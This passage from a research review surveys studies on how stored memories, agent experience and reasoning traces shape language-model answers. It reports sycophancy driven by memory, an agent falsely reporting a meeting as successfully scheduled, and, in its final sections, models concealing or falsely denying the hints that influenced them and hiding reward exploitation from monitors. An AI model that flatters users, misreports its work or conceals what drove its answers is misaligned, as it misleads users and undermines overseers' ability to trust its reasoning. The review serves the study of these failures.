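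The researchers also varied the content and its presentation separately. Extracted notes presented as memories gave a rate of 31.2% on the moral questions. Replacing the notes with the full conversation in the same format reduced the rate to 21.4%, so the content of the notes matters. Removing the memory wording around the conversation reduced it further, to 12.6%. Telling a model that something is a memory therefore seems to increase its influence, even when the model sees the full conversation.

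Replacing Mem0's notes with a summary that recorded both sides of the conversation cut sycophancy on the moral questions from 41.0% to 12.8%. The summary was about as short as typical extracted notes, and accuracy on a separate recall test rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. Bensal and colleagues caution that their method cannot update old summaries, so it would probably perform worse as histories grew longer.

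Xiang and colleagues attribute more of the errors to how models use memories. They tested seven memory systems with Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For three of the systems, 61% to 62% of errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. In one task, the history contained both a user's preference and evidence that should outweigh it, such as a favourite laptop and the better specifications of another laptop. The A-Mem system retrieved both every time when paired with Qwen3-8B, yet Qwen3-8B answered only 26% of these questions correctly. With A-Mem and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 83% of the answers were correct.

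In this study, the full conversation also lowered accuracy substantially. On factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 74% with no history, 62% with the full conversation and between 56% and 63% with memory systems. The difference from MIST may come from what the conversations contain. A full conversation includes any correction the assistant made to the user's claim, which a bare note may omit, but it offers no such protection if nobody questioned the claim.

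Agents that keep their own notes can also go wrong by saving a user's doubtful claim and relying on it in later sessions. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models by having a user make a doubtful claim in one chat, then asking related questions in a new session. In one case, a user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and that everything should go into a "Sentimental Archive". The agent saved this as a preference. When the user later asked for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent told the client to catalogue every item.

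Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. The agents chose what to save, so they may have saved the claims they were already most likely to accept. Interventions on one model, MiniMax-M3, provide stronger evidence. Correcting the saved note reduced later failures by about six percentage points, and a firm instruction not to save such claims reduced them to the level seen in runs with no note. In 38.8% of runs, the note gave the claim more authority than the user had.

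Newer models did much better on this test. GPT-5.5 failed in 71% and 53% of cases in the two agent programs used, while GPT-6 Sol failed in 15% and 13%. Most other experiments on stored memory used models older than GPT-6, so their failure rates probably overstate the problem in current leading systems.

### Reading the highest failure rates

Pulipaka and colleagues found that 18 models had a median failure rate of 53% on tests of whether memories leak into unrelated topics and 97.8% on tests of sycophancy. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates, at 4% and 59%.

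These results come from a stress test, so they don't measure how often an ordinary user would see such failures. The researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then kept the ones that also made other models fail. They gave each model three tries per question and counted the question as failed if any of the three answers was bad. If the tries at each question were independent, a 53% failure rate means that between 22% and 53% of individual answers were bad. Swapping the memories at random between questions cut the failure rate by a factor of two to twelve, so the memories did cause much of the leakage.

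Other evidence suggests the risk extends beyond extracted notes. Mao and colleagues cite *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and colleagues, 2026) among studies in which personal context made models more likely to agree with users.

### The case for memory

Stored notes can also help a model when they are true. When the simulated users in MIST held correct views, memory systems led models to correct between 72% and 87% of their initial errors on moral questions, and about 40% on scientific ones. For scientific questions, giving models the full conversation worked about as well, so extracting notes from it lost little of the benefit.

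Some questions can't be answered well without knowing the user. *PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) used Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. The model had to pick, from about 48 replies on average, the one that had persuaded the post's author. Without the author's history, Llama-3.1-8B ranked the right reply in its top three 36.8% of the time. Training a small set of extra weights on the author's past discussions raised this to 43.0%. Teaching the model to summarise the author's outlook and reason from it before choosing raised it to 45.8%.

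Generic step-by-step reasoning often did worse than no reasoning on this task. This may be because reasoning about which reply is most convincing in general can lead away from the one that convinced a particular person. The gains also depended on having the right person's history. Performance fell when the researchers substituted another author's profile, especially when the two authors seemed similar.

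*PRIME* is weaker evidence for the effect of the notes that chatbots usually store, because the memory that helped was in the model's weights. Adding an author's recent discussions to the prompt as text raised the 36.8% only to 37.2%. PersistBench provides better evidence for text memories. Claude Opus 4.5 fully used the relevant memories on 98% of its 100 questions that need a stored fact, such as a preference or a personal constraint.

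### Is the stored fact relevant?

Whether a change in reasoning counts as good personalisation or as drift depends on whether the stored fact is relevant to the question. That is harder to decide than it sounds, because a fact can be about the right subject and still be no guide to the answer:

| Stored fact | New question | Should the fact affect the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The user is vegetarian | What should I cook tonight? | Yes, it rules out some options |
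| The user likes music with a strong rhythm | Can you find something to help me sleep? | No, the request points the other way |
| The user believes the Great Wall is visible from space | Is the Great Wall visible from space? | It may affect the explanation, but it is not evidence |
| The user is about to retire | Should I invest my bonus in shares? | Yes, although a general answer is possible |

The last row is a problem for DRIFTLENS. Its annotators judged whether each question could be answered correctly without the fact about the user, and the researchers removed the 13% of cases where it could not. But a good adviser often uses facts that a correct general answer could leave out. A stricter test would be whether a well-informed adviser would give both people the same advice. Some of the measured drift might count as reasonable adaptation under that test, though it is hard to see how a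 birthmark or a distinctive nose, which were among the facts used, could justify much of it.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, a benchmark that tests how models use a user's stored preferences. For each preference and request, the right choice is to ignore the preference, let it support a broader answer or let it dominate the answer. When the right choice was to ignore it, people chose correctly 86% of the time. The four models tested did so between 6% and 38% of the time, with GPT-5 at 12%, even though the prompt told them to judge whether each preference applied.

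Their proposed remedy, RP-Reasoner, treats the decision as inference about what the user means:

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

The probability that a user wants something, given how they worded a request, depends on two factors. The prior is how likely they are to want it given what the system remembers. The likelihood is how likely they would be to word the request this way if they wanted it. Suppose a user who is remembered as liking strong rhythms asks for music and mentions sleep. To use invented numbers, the memory alone might give rhythmic music a probability of 70% and calm music 30%. But someone who wants calm music is far more likely to mention sleep, say 20% of the time against 2%. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 for rhythmic music and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for calm music, so the probability that the user wants rhythmic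 music falls to 0.014 / (0.014 + 0.06), or about 19%.

Models can't reliably estimate these probabilities, so RP-Reasoner has a model rank the possible intents on each factor and picks the intent with the best combined rank. With several preferences in the prompt, models handled about a third more cases correctly using this method than with the best alternative prompt. It also fixed about 80% of a set of known failures from a commercial assistant, but because the set contained only failures, the result doesn't show how many good answers the method might make worse.

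A simpler approach is to filter memories before they reach the model, but similarity in meaning is a poor measure of relevance. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found in *OP-Bench* that memory systems retrieved entries even for completely unrelated questions. On questions designed to look personal when they were not, the retrieved memories were often very similar to the question but still misled models.

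Pulipaka and colleagues found that filtering memories reduced some failures but increased others. Requiring a high similarity score eliminated leakage between topics and cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but failures on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%. Having a language model choose the memories reduced leakage from 50% to 31% and raised failures on questions that needed a memory from 19% to 27%, but left sycophancy almost unchanged. This is probably because a filter for relevance keeps a user's mistaken belief about the Great Wall when the question is about the Great Wall.

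Instructions have a similar drawback. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate, its accuracy on conflicts between memory and evidence rose by 32 points with the full dialogue, but its accuracy on requests that called for personalisation fell by 13 to 21 points across the memory setups they tried.

In PersistBench, however, how well a model used needed memories was only weakly related to how often it made either kind of error. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score on useful memories and one of the lower leakage rates, at 18%, while Llama 4 Maverick failed on 59% of both kinds of question.

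## How agents reuse their own past experience

An AI agent works on a task by taking an action, such as a click or a command, observing the result and choosing the next action. Many agents save records of this work as well as facts about the user, and add the records to the prompt when a similar task comes up.

Some systems store whole trajectories, meaning the full sequence of actions and results. Others have a language model read the trajectory and write a rule. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, give the example of an agent in a simulated kitchen that tries to heat a tomato without picking it up, so nothing happens. A trajectory store would keep the command and the response. A rule store might keep "pick up the food before heating it", which is shorter and also applies to potatoes. But the model has to guess which action caused the failure, and it might write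 "the microwave is broken" instead. Storing the trajectory avoids that guess, though the agent can still copy bad actions from it.

### Copying from similar tasks

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a new task closely resembles one retrieved from memory, the agent's output tends to resemble the retrieved output. They call this experience-following. They studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path over the next few seconds, and one identified attacks from network traffic.

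The health-records agent retrieved four similar past tasks for each new one. The researchers measured input similarity as the cosine between numerical representations of the new and retrieved questions, and output similarity with a tool that detects copied code. Both similarities rose as the memory filled up and the agent found closer matches.

This correlation alone is weak evidence of copying. Similar questions usually need similar code, so an agent that ignored its memory would show some of the same pattern. The researchers also plotted running averages, and any two quantities that rise as the memory grows will appear correlated.

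A second test, on the driving agent, gives stronger evidence. The researchers retrieved the same past situations but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. Performance improved immediately, so the agent was using the stored paths. The gap between performance with the correct paths and with the original ones widened over time when the agent saved every attempt or a language model chose which ones to save. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation, in which the agent imitates a flawed path, saves its own flawed version and later retrieves it.

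What an agent saves therefore matters a great deal. These are the success rates under four policies:

| What the agent saved | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

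The last policy stands in for careful human review. An agent in ordinary use rarely has known answers to check against, so the third row better indicates what it could achieve alone. The policy in that row helped greatly with health records but made the driving agent perform worse than if it had saved nothing.

Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records that had proved unhelpful. In the test on health records, they deleted any memory record that the agent had retrieved at least five times if the average score on those tasks was 0.7 or lower. A record retrieved for ten tasks would be deleted even if the agent got six of them right. Accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7%, and the memory shrank from 1,012 records to 784. Many of the deleted records came from tasks that looked similar to the new ones but led to quite different outputs.

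Deletion also requires reliable judgments. When a language model's judgments replaced the known answers, the same approach lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%.

### When a faulty rule produces its own evidence

Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways an error can persist. An error propagates when the agent retrieves a faulty rule and acts on it. The agent reproduces the error when those actions enter its records and it infers the faulty rule from them again.

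Suppose the kitchen agent has a stored rule to search every cabinet before using the microwave. The agent searches the cabinets, heats the food and succeeds. A model that later reads this successful run may conclude that the search was necessary and write the same rule again. Deleting the original rule would not prevent this, because the run would still be in memory.

The paper breaks the risk down into three probabilities:

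P(a new faulty rule enters memory by this route) = q × α × η

Here q is the chance that the runs used to write a new rule include one where the agent had a faulty rule in its prompt. The chance that the new rule is then faulty is α, and the chance that the system saves it is η. If q, α and η were 50%, 40% and 50%, the route would add a faulty rule 10% of the time.

The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, sets η to zero. The agent keeps its trajectories and their outcomes, writes guidance from them when past results suggest that guidance will help, and discards it after the task. Bad guidance can still affect later tasks because the agent keeps the trajectories it shaped.

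Wang and colleagues tested this on household, shopping and science tasks in text form, using Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma 4 31B. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. The researchers then froze its memory and gave it new tasks. These are the averages over the nine combinations of model and task:

| What the agent kept | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
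| Rules | 49.0% |
| Trajectories and rules | 49.3% |
| Trajectories | 53.5% |
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

The paper's title overstates these results, because agents did better on average with every kind of memory than with none. The results support the narrower claim that adding stored rules to stored trajectories usually made agents worse, although Gemma did better with both on the shopping and science tasks.

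In the most direct test, agents wrote guidance for each task, and the only thing varied was whether they kept it afterwards. On household tasks, Llama succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. For Qwen, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. Both models also did better on shopping tasks when they discarded the guidance.

Keeping rules clearly did harm in these experiments, but propagation alone could explain that. To look for reproduction, Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as suspect if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on other tasks. They then checked which earlier rules had been in the prompt during the runs that led to each new rule. In most of the six settings they examined, rules with a suspect ancestor were more often suspect than rules without one, by up to 55 percentage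 points. A difficult type of task could produce the same pattern, because every generation of rules about it would accompany failures. The researchers acknowledge that this analysis cannot show causation, so reproduction remains plausible, but nobody has yet isolated it.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a single false note can do lasting harm. It describes edits to the text files in which agents recorded what they had learned. One agent that was weak at building towers had noted that it must throw its blocks into place. Deleting that belief significantly raised its score, while deleting a correct technique from another agent's file lowered that agent's performance.

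### Lessons that improve performance

Other systems have had good results with stored rules. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents ReMe, which compares an agent's successful and failed attempts and extracts short lessons, each with a description of when to use it. For a new task, ReMe retrieves five lessons and rewrites them to fit. It deletes any lesson it has retrieved at least five times if the agent succeeded in half of those tasks or fewer.

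With ReMe, the small model Qwen3-8B improved from 15.0% to 24.7% on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, and from 40.3% to 45.2% on a test of tool use. Cao and colleagues conclude that memory let it outperform the larger Qwen3-14B, which had no memory. It was slightly more likely to succeed at least once in four tries (55.0% against 54.7%), but Qwen3-14B had a slightly higher average success rate.

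Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, store tips, each with a condition for using it, concrete steps and a reference to the run it came from. If an agent fails to check out of an online shop, adds a missing payment method and then succeeds, the tip might be that "when checkout or payment operations fail", the agent should look for a payment method before retrying.

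On AppWorld tasks that had not contributed any tips, GPT-4.1 improved from 69.6% to 73.2%. AppWorld also groups tasks into scenarios, usually with three variants each, and counts a scenario only if the agent completes every variant. The scenario score rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. The tips may therefore have made the agent more consistent, although it completed only six more tasks out of 168 and eight more scenarios out of 56.

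### What the agent writes down

Part of the difference between these results comes from which attempts the lessons are drawn from. When ReMe saved lessons from every new attempt, Qwen3-8B scored 40.8% on the tool-use test, barely above its score without memory. Saving lessons only from successes raised this to 44.3%. Cao and colleagues suggest that a single failed run often gives too little information to identify what went wrong.

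The model that writes the lessons also matters. In a version of ReMe with a fixed memory, Qwen3-8B scored 44.5% with lessons it wrote itself and 47.8% with lessons written by Qwen3-32B. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a stricter prompt, which allows a lesson only if an observed result connects a particular choice to progress or to avoiding an error, and only if the lesson is still useful without the details of the original task.

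A rule that seems sound by itself can still make an agent worse when combined with other guidance. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 screen new rules before Qwen saved them, which raised Qwen's success on shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved rules to Anti-Persistence lowered the score from 56.0% to 44.0%.

### Matching a lesson to a task

A correct lesson can also do harm when an agent applies it in the wrong situation. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model judged that the agent had followed something in its memory in 52% of cases. Of these, the stored item was wrong in 70, valid but not applicable in 41, and valid but misused in 45. In the other 28, the agent overlooked a better item.

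The other 171 failures had no clear link to memory, and some would probably have happened anyway. When the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the time on tasks it had usually solved before. Counting every new failure as harm from memory would therefore overstate the harm.

Fang and colleagues found that results depended on how closely a stored task had to match the new one. With tips drawn from whole tasks, the agent's success rate was 72.0% at a minimum similarity of 0.6 and 70.2% at 0.5. When they kept the 0.5 threshold but used tips from only the three closest matches, success fell to 66.7%, below the 69.6% without tips. They suggest that the limit of three excluded useful tips, which could explain a smaller gain but not why the agent did worse than with no tips. It completed only five fewer tasks than it did without tips, so the difference may be chance.

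Retrieval also depends on which description of a lesson the agent compares with the new task. ReMe retrieved lessons most effectively when it used a description of the situation in which each lesson applied, rather than the wording of the task the lesson came from.

Lee and colleagues instead let the agent check a lesson before relying on it. Their system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to the run it came from and tells the agent to consult that run if the lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failure. Across eight sets of tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 79.5% without memory, 87.0% with lessons alone and 90.2% with the links. Failures on tasks it usually solved without memory fell from 6.5% with lessons alone to 4.5% with the links. Some of this improvement may come from the instruction to check, which the agent with lessons alone did not receive.

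WikiTrace combines rules with trajectories, as did the agents that performed poorly in Wang's experiments. Wang's agents received both in the prompt, but WikiTrace's agent opens a trajectory only when it needs one. WikiTrace also builds its memory once, from runs made without memory, so a faulty rule cannot affect the runs that later rules come from.

### Keeping feedback from the environment

An agent can correct a bad lesson only if it notices and remembers what happened when it acted. *AMBER* (Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this within single web tasks. Some agents rewrote their notes at every step, while others could only add to them. Two steps after an error message entered the notes, 25.6% of the rewritten notes still contained it, and after five steps 0.8% did. The agents that rewrote their notes repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for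 those that only added to them.

Even accurate experience can become harmful if the environment changes without an error message. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that schedules a meeting by listing people under "attendees". The calendar then renames that field "guests" but still accepts the old name and ignores the people listed under it. On the next task, the agent writes "attendees" again, creates a meeting with no participants and reports success.

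Xu and colleagues ran such tests on six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3. None of the six came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. When the documentation left out what a value meant, agents succeeded 63% of the time without experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. Agents with experience consulted the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid.

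Telling the agents that the tool had changed barely helped. Having them check the stored result after each action worked but more than doubled the number of model calls. In a further test, the researchers wrote the earlier task by hand and included one such check. This removed most of the harm, because the agents copied the check along with the outdated command.

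## Does explicit reasoning correct these influences or conceal them?

A reasoning trace gives a model a chance to set aside a misleading remark, note or earlier reply, and it gives the user something to inspect. Either benefit can occur without the other, because a model can reject a user's wrong suggestion without mentioning it, or follow the suggestion and say so. Researchers therefore measure separately whether reasoning weakens the effect of such text on the answer and whether the trace mentions that effect.

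### Does reasoning reduce sycophancy?

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on about 6,000 questions. Half had a correct answer and half, such as everyday moral dilemmas, did not. The prompt then suggested an option the model had not chosen by itself, either as the user's guess or as the view of a Stanford professor. Each model answered once directly and once after reasoning step by step. The table shows how often models switched to the suggested answer on factual questions they had got right without a suggestion.

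| Model | User's guess, direct → with reasoning | Professor's view, direct → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38% → 8% | 84% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% → 25% | 51% → 18% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% → 24% | 77% → 44% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% → 14% | 50% → 23% |
| o3-mini | 5% → 1% | 22% → 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% → 17% | 16% → 25% |

Reasoning reduced sycophancy on average and in five of the six models, but it made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more sycophantic. Across all questions, by the paper's counts, reasoning removed sycophancy in 8,467 cases and introduced it in 3,176. Claude accounted for 1,338 of the new cases but only 449 of the corrected ones. All six models are now old.

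A model that rejects the user's suggestion sometimes picks a third answer instead of returning to its original one. When Llama 3.1 reasoned about a question that included a user's guess, it picked a third answer 31% of the time, compared with 4% when it answered directly. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign of independent thinking. But the model gave its original answers without reasoning, so reasoning might have changed some of them even without the user's guess.

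The team also tracked three open models' preferences during the trace, using a tool that translates activations into next-word probabilities. When the prompt contained a suggestion, the models already leaned towards it at the first output token. This lean grew in traces that ended in sycophancy and reversed in those that reasoning corrected. The researchers conclude that the input doesn't determine the outcome. But they had sorted the traces by final answer, so the average curves were bound to end on different sides.

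### Where agreement sets in

Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the sentences that commit a model to a user's mistake. The experiment used four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. A simulated user talked about a personal connection to a topic, then asked a school science question and suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko kept only questions that the model usually answered correctly without this pressure. The next step was to resample the trace around each sentence, as Bogdan and colleagues had done, and calculate:

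importance = accuracy without the sentence − accuracy with the sentence

A sentence is a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 50 percentage points. In one conversation, the user's grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami, and the user suggested that tidal waves were among the main events at the edges of tectonic plates. The model first favoured the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, but began to favour the user's answer in its fifth sentence, which mentioned the destroyed village.

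In a distilled Llama model, sycophantic anchors were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the trace. Across the four models, probes for sycophancy were right 55% to 68% of the time at the end of the prompt and 73% to 78% at the anchor, where guessing would give 50%. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during reasoning and that the prompt does not determine it.

The results support a weaker claim. For three of the four models, the probe's accuracy was already 63% or higher at the end of the prompt. Anchors that early in the trace could also reflect a strong influence from the prompt. The number of anchors is also hard to reconcile with a single moment of commitment. The paper reports 1,462 of them for the Llama model, which produced 101 sycophantic traces. Since each anchor lowers the chance of a right answer by at least 50 percentage points, that chance would have to recover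 and fall again more than a dozen times in a typical trace.

### When a model has the right information but doesn't act on it

Reasoning might also help a model use information it already has. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-OSS 20B in a small maze drawn in text. The agent had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each of 3,194 decisions, the researchers recorded the move it made after reasoning and the move it made when forced to choose immediately.

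They estimated the model's beliefs with probes that read its position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. They estimated how much it valued each situation from the moves it chose. The belief–action gap is then:

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

Both values are averages over the possible situations, weighted by the probabilities the probes give. Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the key is to the agent's right and a 20% chance that it is to the left. A step towards the key is worth 1 and a step away is worth 0. Moving right then has an expected value of 0.8 and moving left 0.2, so the gap for an agent that moves left is 0.6. Knowing where the key was would raise the expected value from 0.8 to 1, which adds another 0.2. The expected regret of moving left is the total, 0.8.

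| Before → after reasoning | All 3,194 decisions | 762 decisions in situations new to the probes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 → 0.582 | 0.700 → 0.670 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 → 0.268 | 0.316 → 0.199 |
| Value of knowing the exact situation | 0.214 → 0.314 | 0.384 → 0.472 |

Reasoning cut the gap by about 40%, but total regret fell much less because the probes decoded the situation less precisely afterwards. In new situations, the position probe's top prediction was right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the model's moves became more consistent with its beliefs, but the beliefs did not become sharper.

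A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a better move, because the values are estimated from the model's own choices. The estimates were also poor, predicting only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the estimates fitting the model's moves better after reasoning.

For 1,276 of the decisions, the researchers forced the model to choose a move at many points in the trace. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through.

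Corrected factual mistakes explained few of these changes. In a smaller sample, the researchers also asked the model six questions about its situation at each point. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with a change in whether any of its answers was correct. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) also found a gap between a model's beliefs and its actions in strategic games, even when the model had stated its beliefs.

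Text in the reasoning trace can easily push a model's choice in the wrong direction. When Okcu and colleagues added a one-sentence claim that the second-choice move was correct, the model always switched if the probability of its eventual move was below 70%, and switched 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

Some weaknesses persist whether a model reasons or not. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), four models judged sources with valid statistics and sources with impossible ones. Their scores for the two groups differed by no more than 0.03, whether reasoning was on or off.

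### Does the trace mention the cue?

In a hint experiment, a model answers a multiple-choice question with and without a cue that points to a particular option. If the cue changes the answer, researchers check whether the model's reasoning trace mentions the cue. Turpin and colleagues established this method in 2023 and, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), found that cues such as an expert's suggested answer influenced models that never mentioned them.

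Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the method to models trained to reason at length. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models and found 10,276 answers that had changed to the hinted option. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure, but this doesn't show that disclosure has improved. Young's hints were more explicit, the standard for acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed between the two studies.

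The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on what counts as one. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a system based mainly on keywords found acknowledgements in 97.3% of cases. The rate was 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 was used to classify whether the trace relied on the opinion. The traces nearly always mentioned the professor, but often left out that the opinion had affected the answer. Young also compared single runs with and without each hint, so some answers may have changed for reasons other than the hint, and in those cases omitting it from the trace would not conceal an influence.

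Users who read only the final answer learn much less about what influenced it than those who also read the reasoning trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had changed. The model acknowledged the hint in its trace but not in its answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 newer open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The cue was a preference of the user's, such as a political leaning. It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which is how an agent might receive a stored memory. Some cues stated the preference, while others were emails or browsing records from which the model had to infer it. The main measure was:

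undisclosed following = share of answers that match the preference × (1 − share of those whose trace states a decision to tailor the answer)

If half the answers matched the preference and 40% of their traces stated a decision to follow it, the rate of undisclosed following would be 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. On all 15 models, the rate of undisclosed following was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue came from a tool. Among matching answers, traces also stated the decision less often when the model had to infer the preference.

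Chance matches could explain part of this difference. Each question had two sides, and the researchers tested cues for both, so a model that ignored the cue would still often match it. Overall, between 43% and 58% of answers matched the cue. If cues from tools had less effect, more of their matches would be accidental, and there would be no influence to disclose in those traces.

The trace helped little in detecting tailored answers. GPT-5.6 Luna, acting as a monitor, distinguished them from other answers with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73. Giving it the trace as well as the answer raised the AUC by at most 0.02, with no clear benefit for cues from tools. With more reasoning, the two GPT-OSS models followed cues without disclosing it less often, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did not. These studies cover open-weight models, so their rates may not apply to the leading closed systems of late 2026.

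### From omission to concealment

A missing cue doesn't show that a model concealed it. Zaman and Srivastava's point that any short account is incomplete applies here, and there are also more specific explanations, which predict different results:

| Why the trace might omit the cue | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|
| The model has no access to the cue's effect | It cannot say whether its answer would change without the cue |
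| Training favours tidy explanations | It reports the cue in some settings or samples but leaves it out of others |
| The cue acted before reasoning began | The cue changes the answer even when the trace comes from a run without it |

Zaman and Srivastava tested the last prediction by swapping traces between prompts:

direct effect = P(hinted answer | hinted question, original trace) − P(hinted answer | plain question, original trace)

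indirect effect = P(hinted answer | plain question, hinted trace) − P(hinted answer | plain question, original trace)

The direct effect measures influence that bypasses the trace, and the indirect effect measures influence that the trace carries, even if its text never mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, all three small models showed a clear indirect effect on all three sets of questions, often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was usually larger when metadata gave the answer away, and the indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the hinted option. The indirect effects fit the gradual influence that Macar and colleagues found in transplanted traces. These tests show how the influence reached the answer but not when it began, because a lean toward an answer formed during prefill could later shape the trace.

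*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) seems to point the other way. At least one step mattered to the answer in 58% of responses without a cue, but in only 15% of responses with one. Both results could be right, because if the cue stays in the prompt, it can keep pushing the model towards the same answer whatever happens to any one step.

Other experiments test whether models have access to a cue's effect. In the steering experiments, researchers imposed choices that models then defended, and the prompt contained no text the models could cite as the cause. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains models to say whether removing a cue would change their answer. It reports that the models' explanations tracked later changes in their behaviour, even though the training examples described the old behaviour. This suggests that models can learn some access to such effects, but not that models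 without this training already have it.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) studied whether models can detect a concept that researchers have added to their activations. Signs of detection appeared in the middle layers and faded in the last ones. One possible reason is that training discourages models from making unusual claims about themselves, but the paper did not test this. The most direct test would be to compare a base model with the same model after further training.

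The evidence that reporting habits matter is better. Keyword searches found the hint in 93.0% of GPT-OSS 120B's traces and in none of its final answers, so lack of access cannot explain why the answers omitted it. When Gema and colleagues told models to name the source of each relevant piece of information, GLM 5.2 and both DeepSeek V4 models followed cues from tools without disclosing it less often. However, the same instruction made the Qwen 3.5 models follow cues in the user's message without disclosing it more often.

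Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question. For Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor hint was close to 90%. They take the rise with more samples as a sign that single traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But, as with pass@k, this chance rises with more samples whenever a single trace has any chance of mentioning the hint. A 13% chance per trace would give 89% over 16 traces. Their judge was also unreliable, since only 36% of the mentions it reported were correct.

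Models may also not mention cues that they resist. When Feng and colleagues examined traces in which reasoning had corrected sycophancy, the most common pattern was to ignore the suggestion completely. A monitor that treated every unmentioned cue as concealed would flag these successful corrections as well as cases of actual concealment.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which models used hints but wrote that they had not seen any. These false denials are harder to excuse, because the hint was in the prompt, so lack of access to its effect cannot explain them. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models also did not admit the influence of reasons that researchers had planted in their reasoning traces, such as a claim that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name.

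The evidence of concealment would be stronger if a model could correctly predict a cue's effect when asked separately but left it out when explaining its answer. None of these experiments measures both on the same cues.
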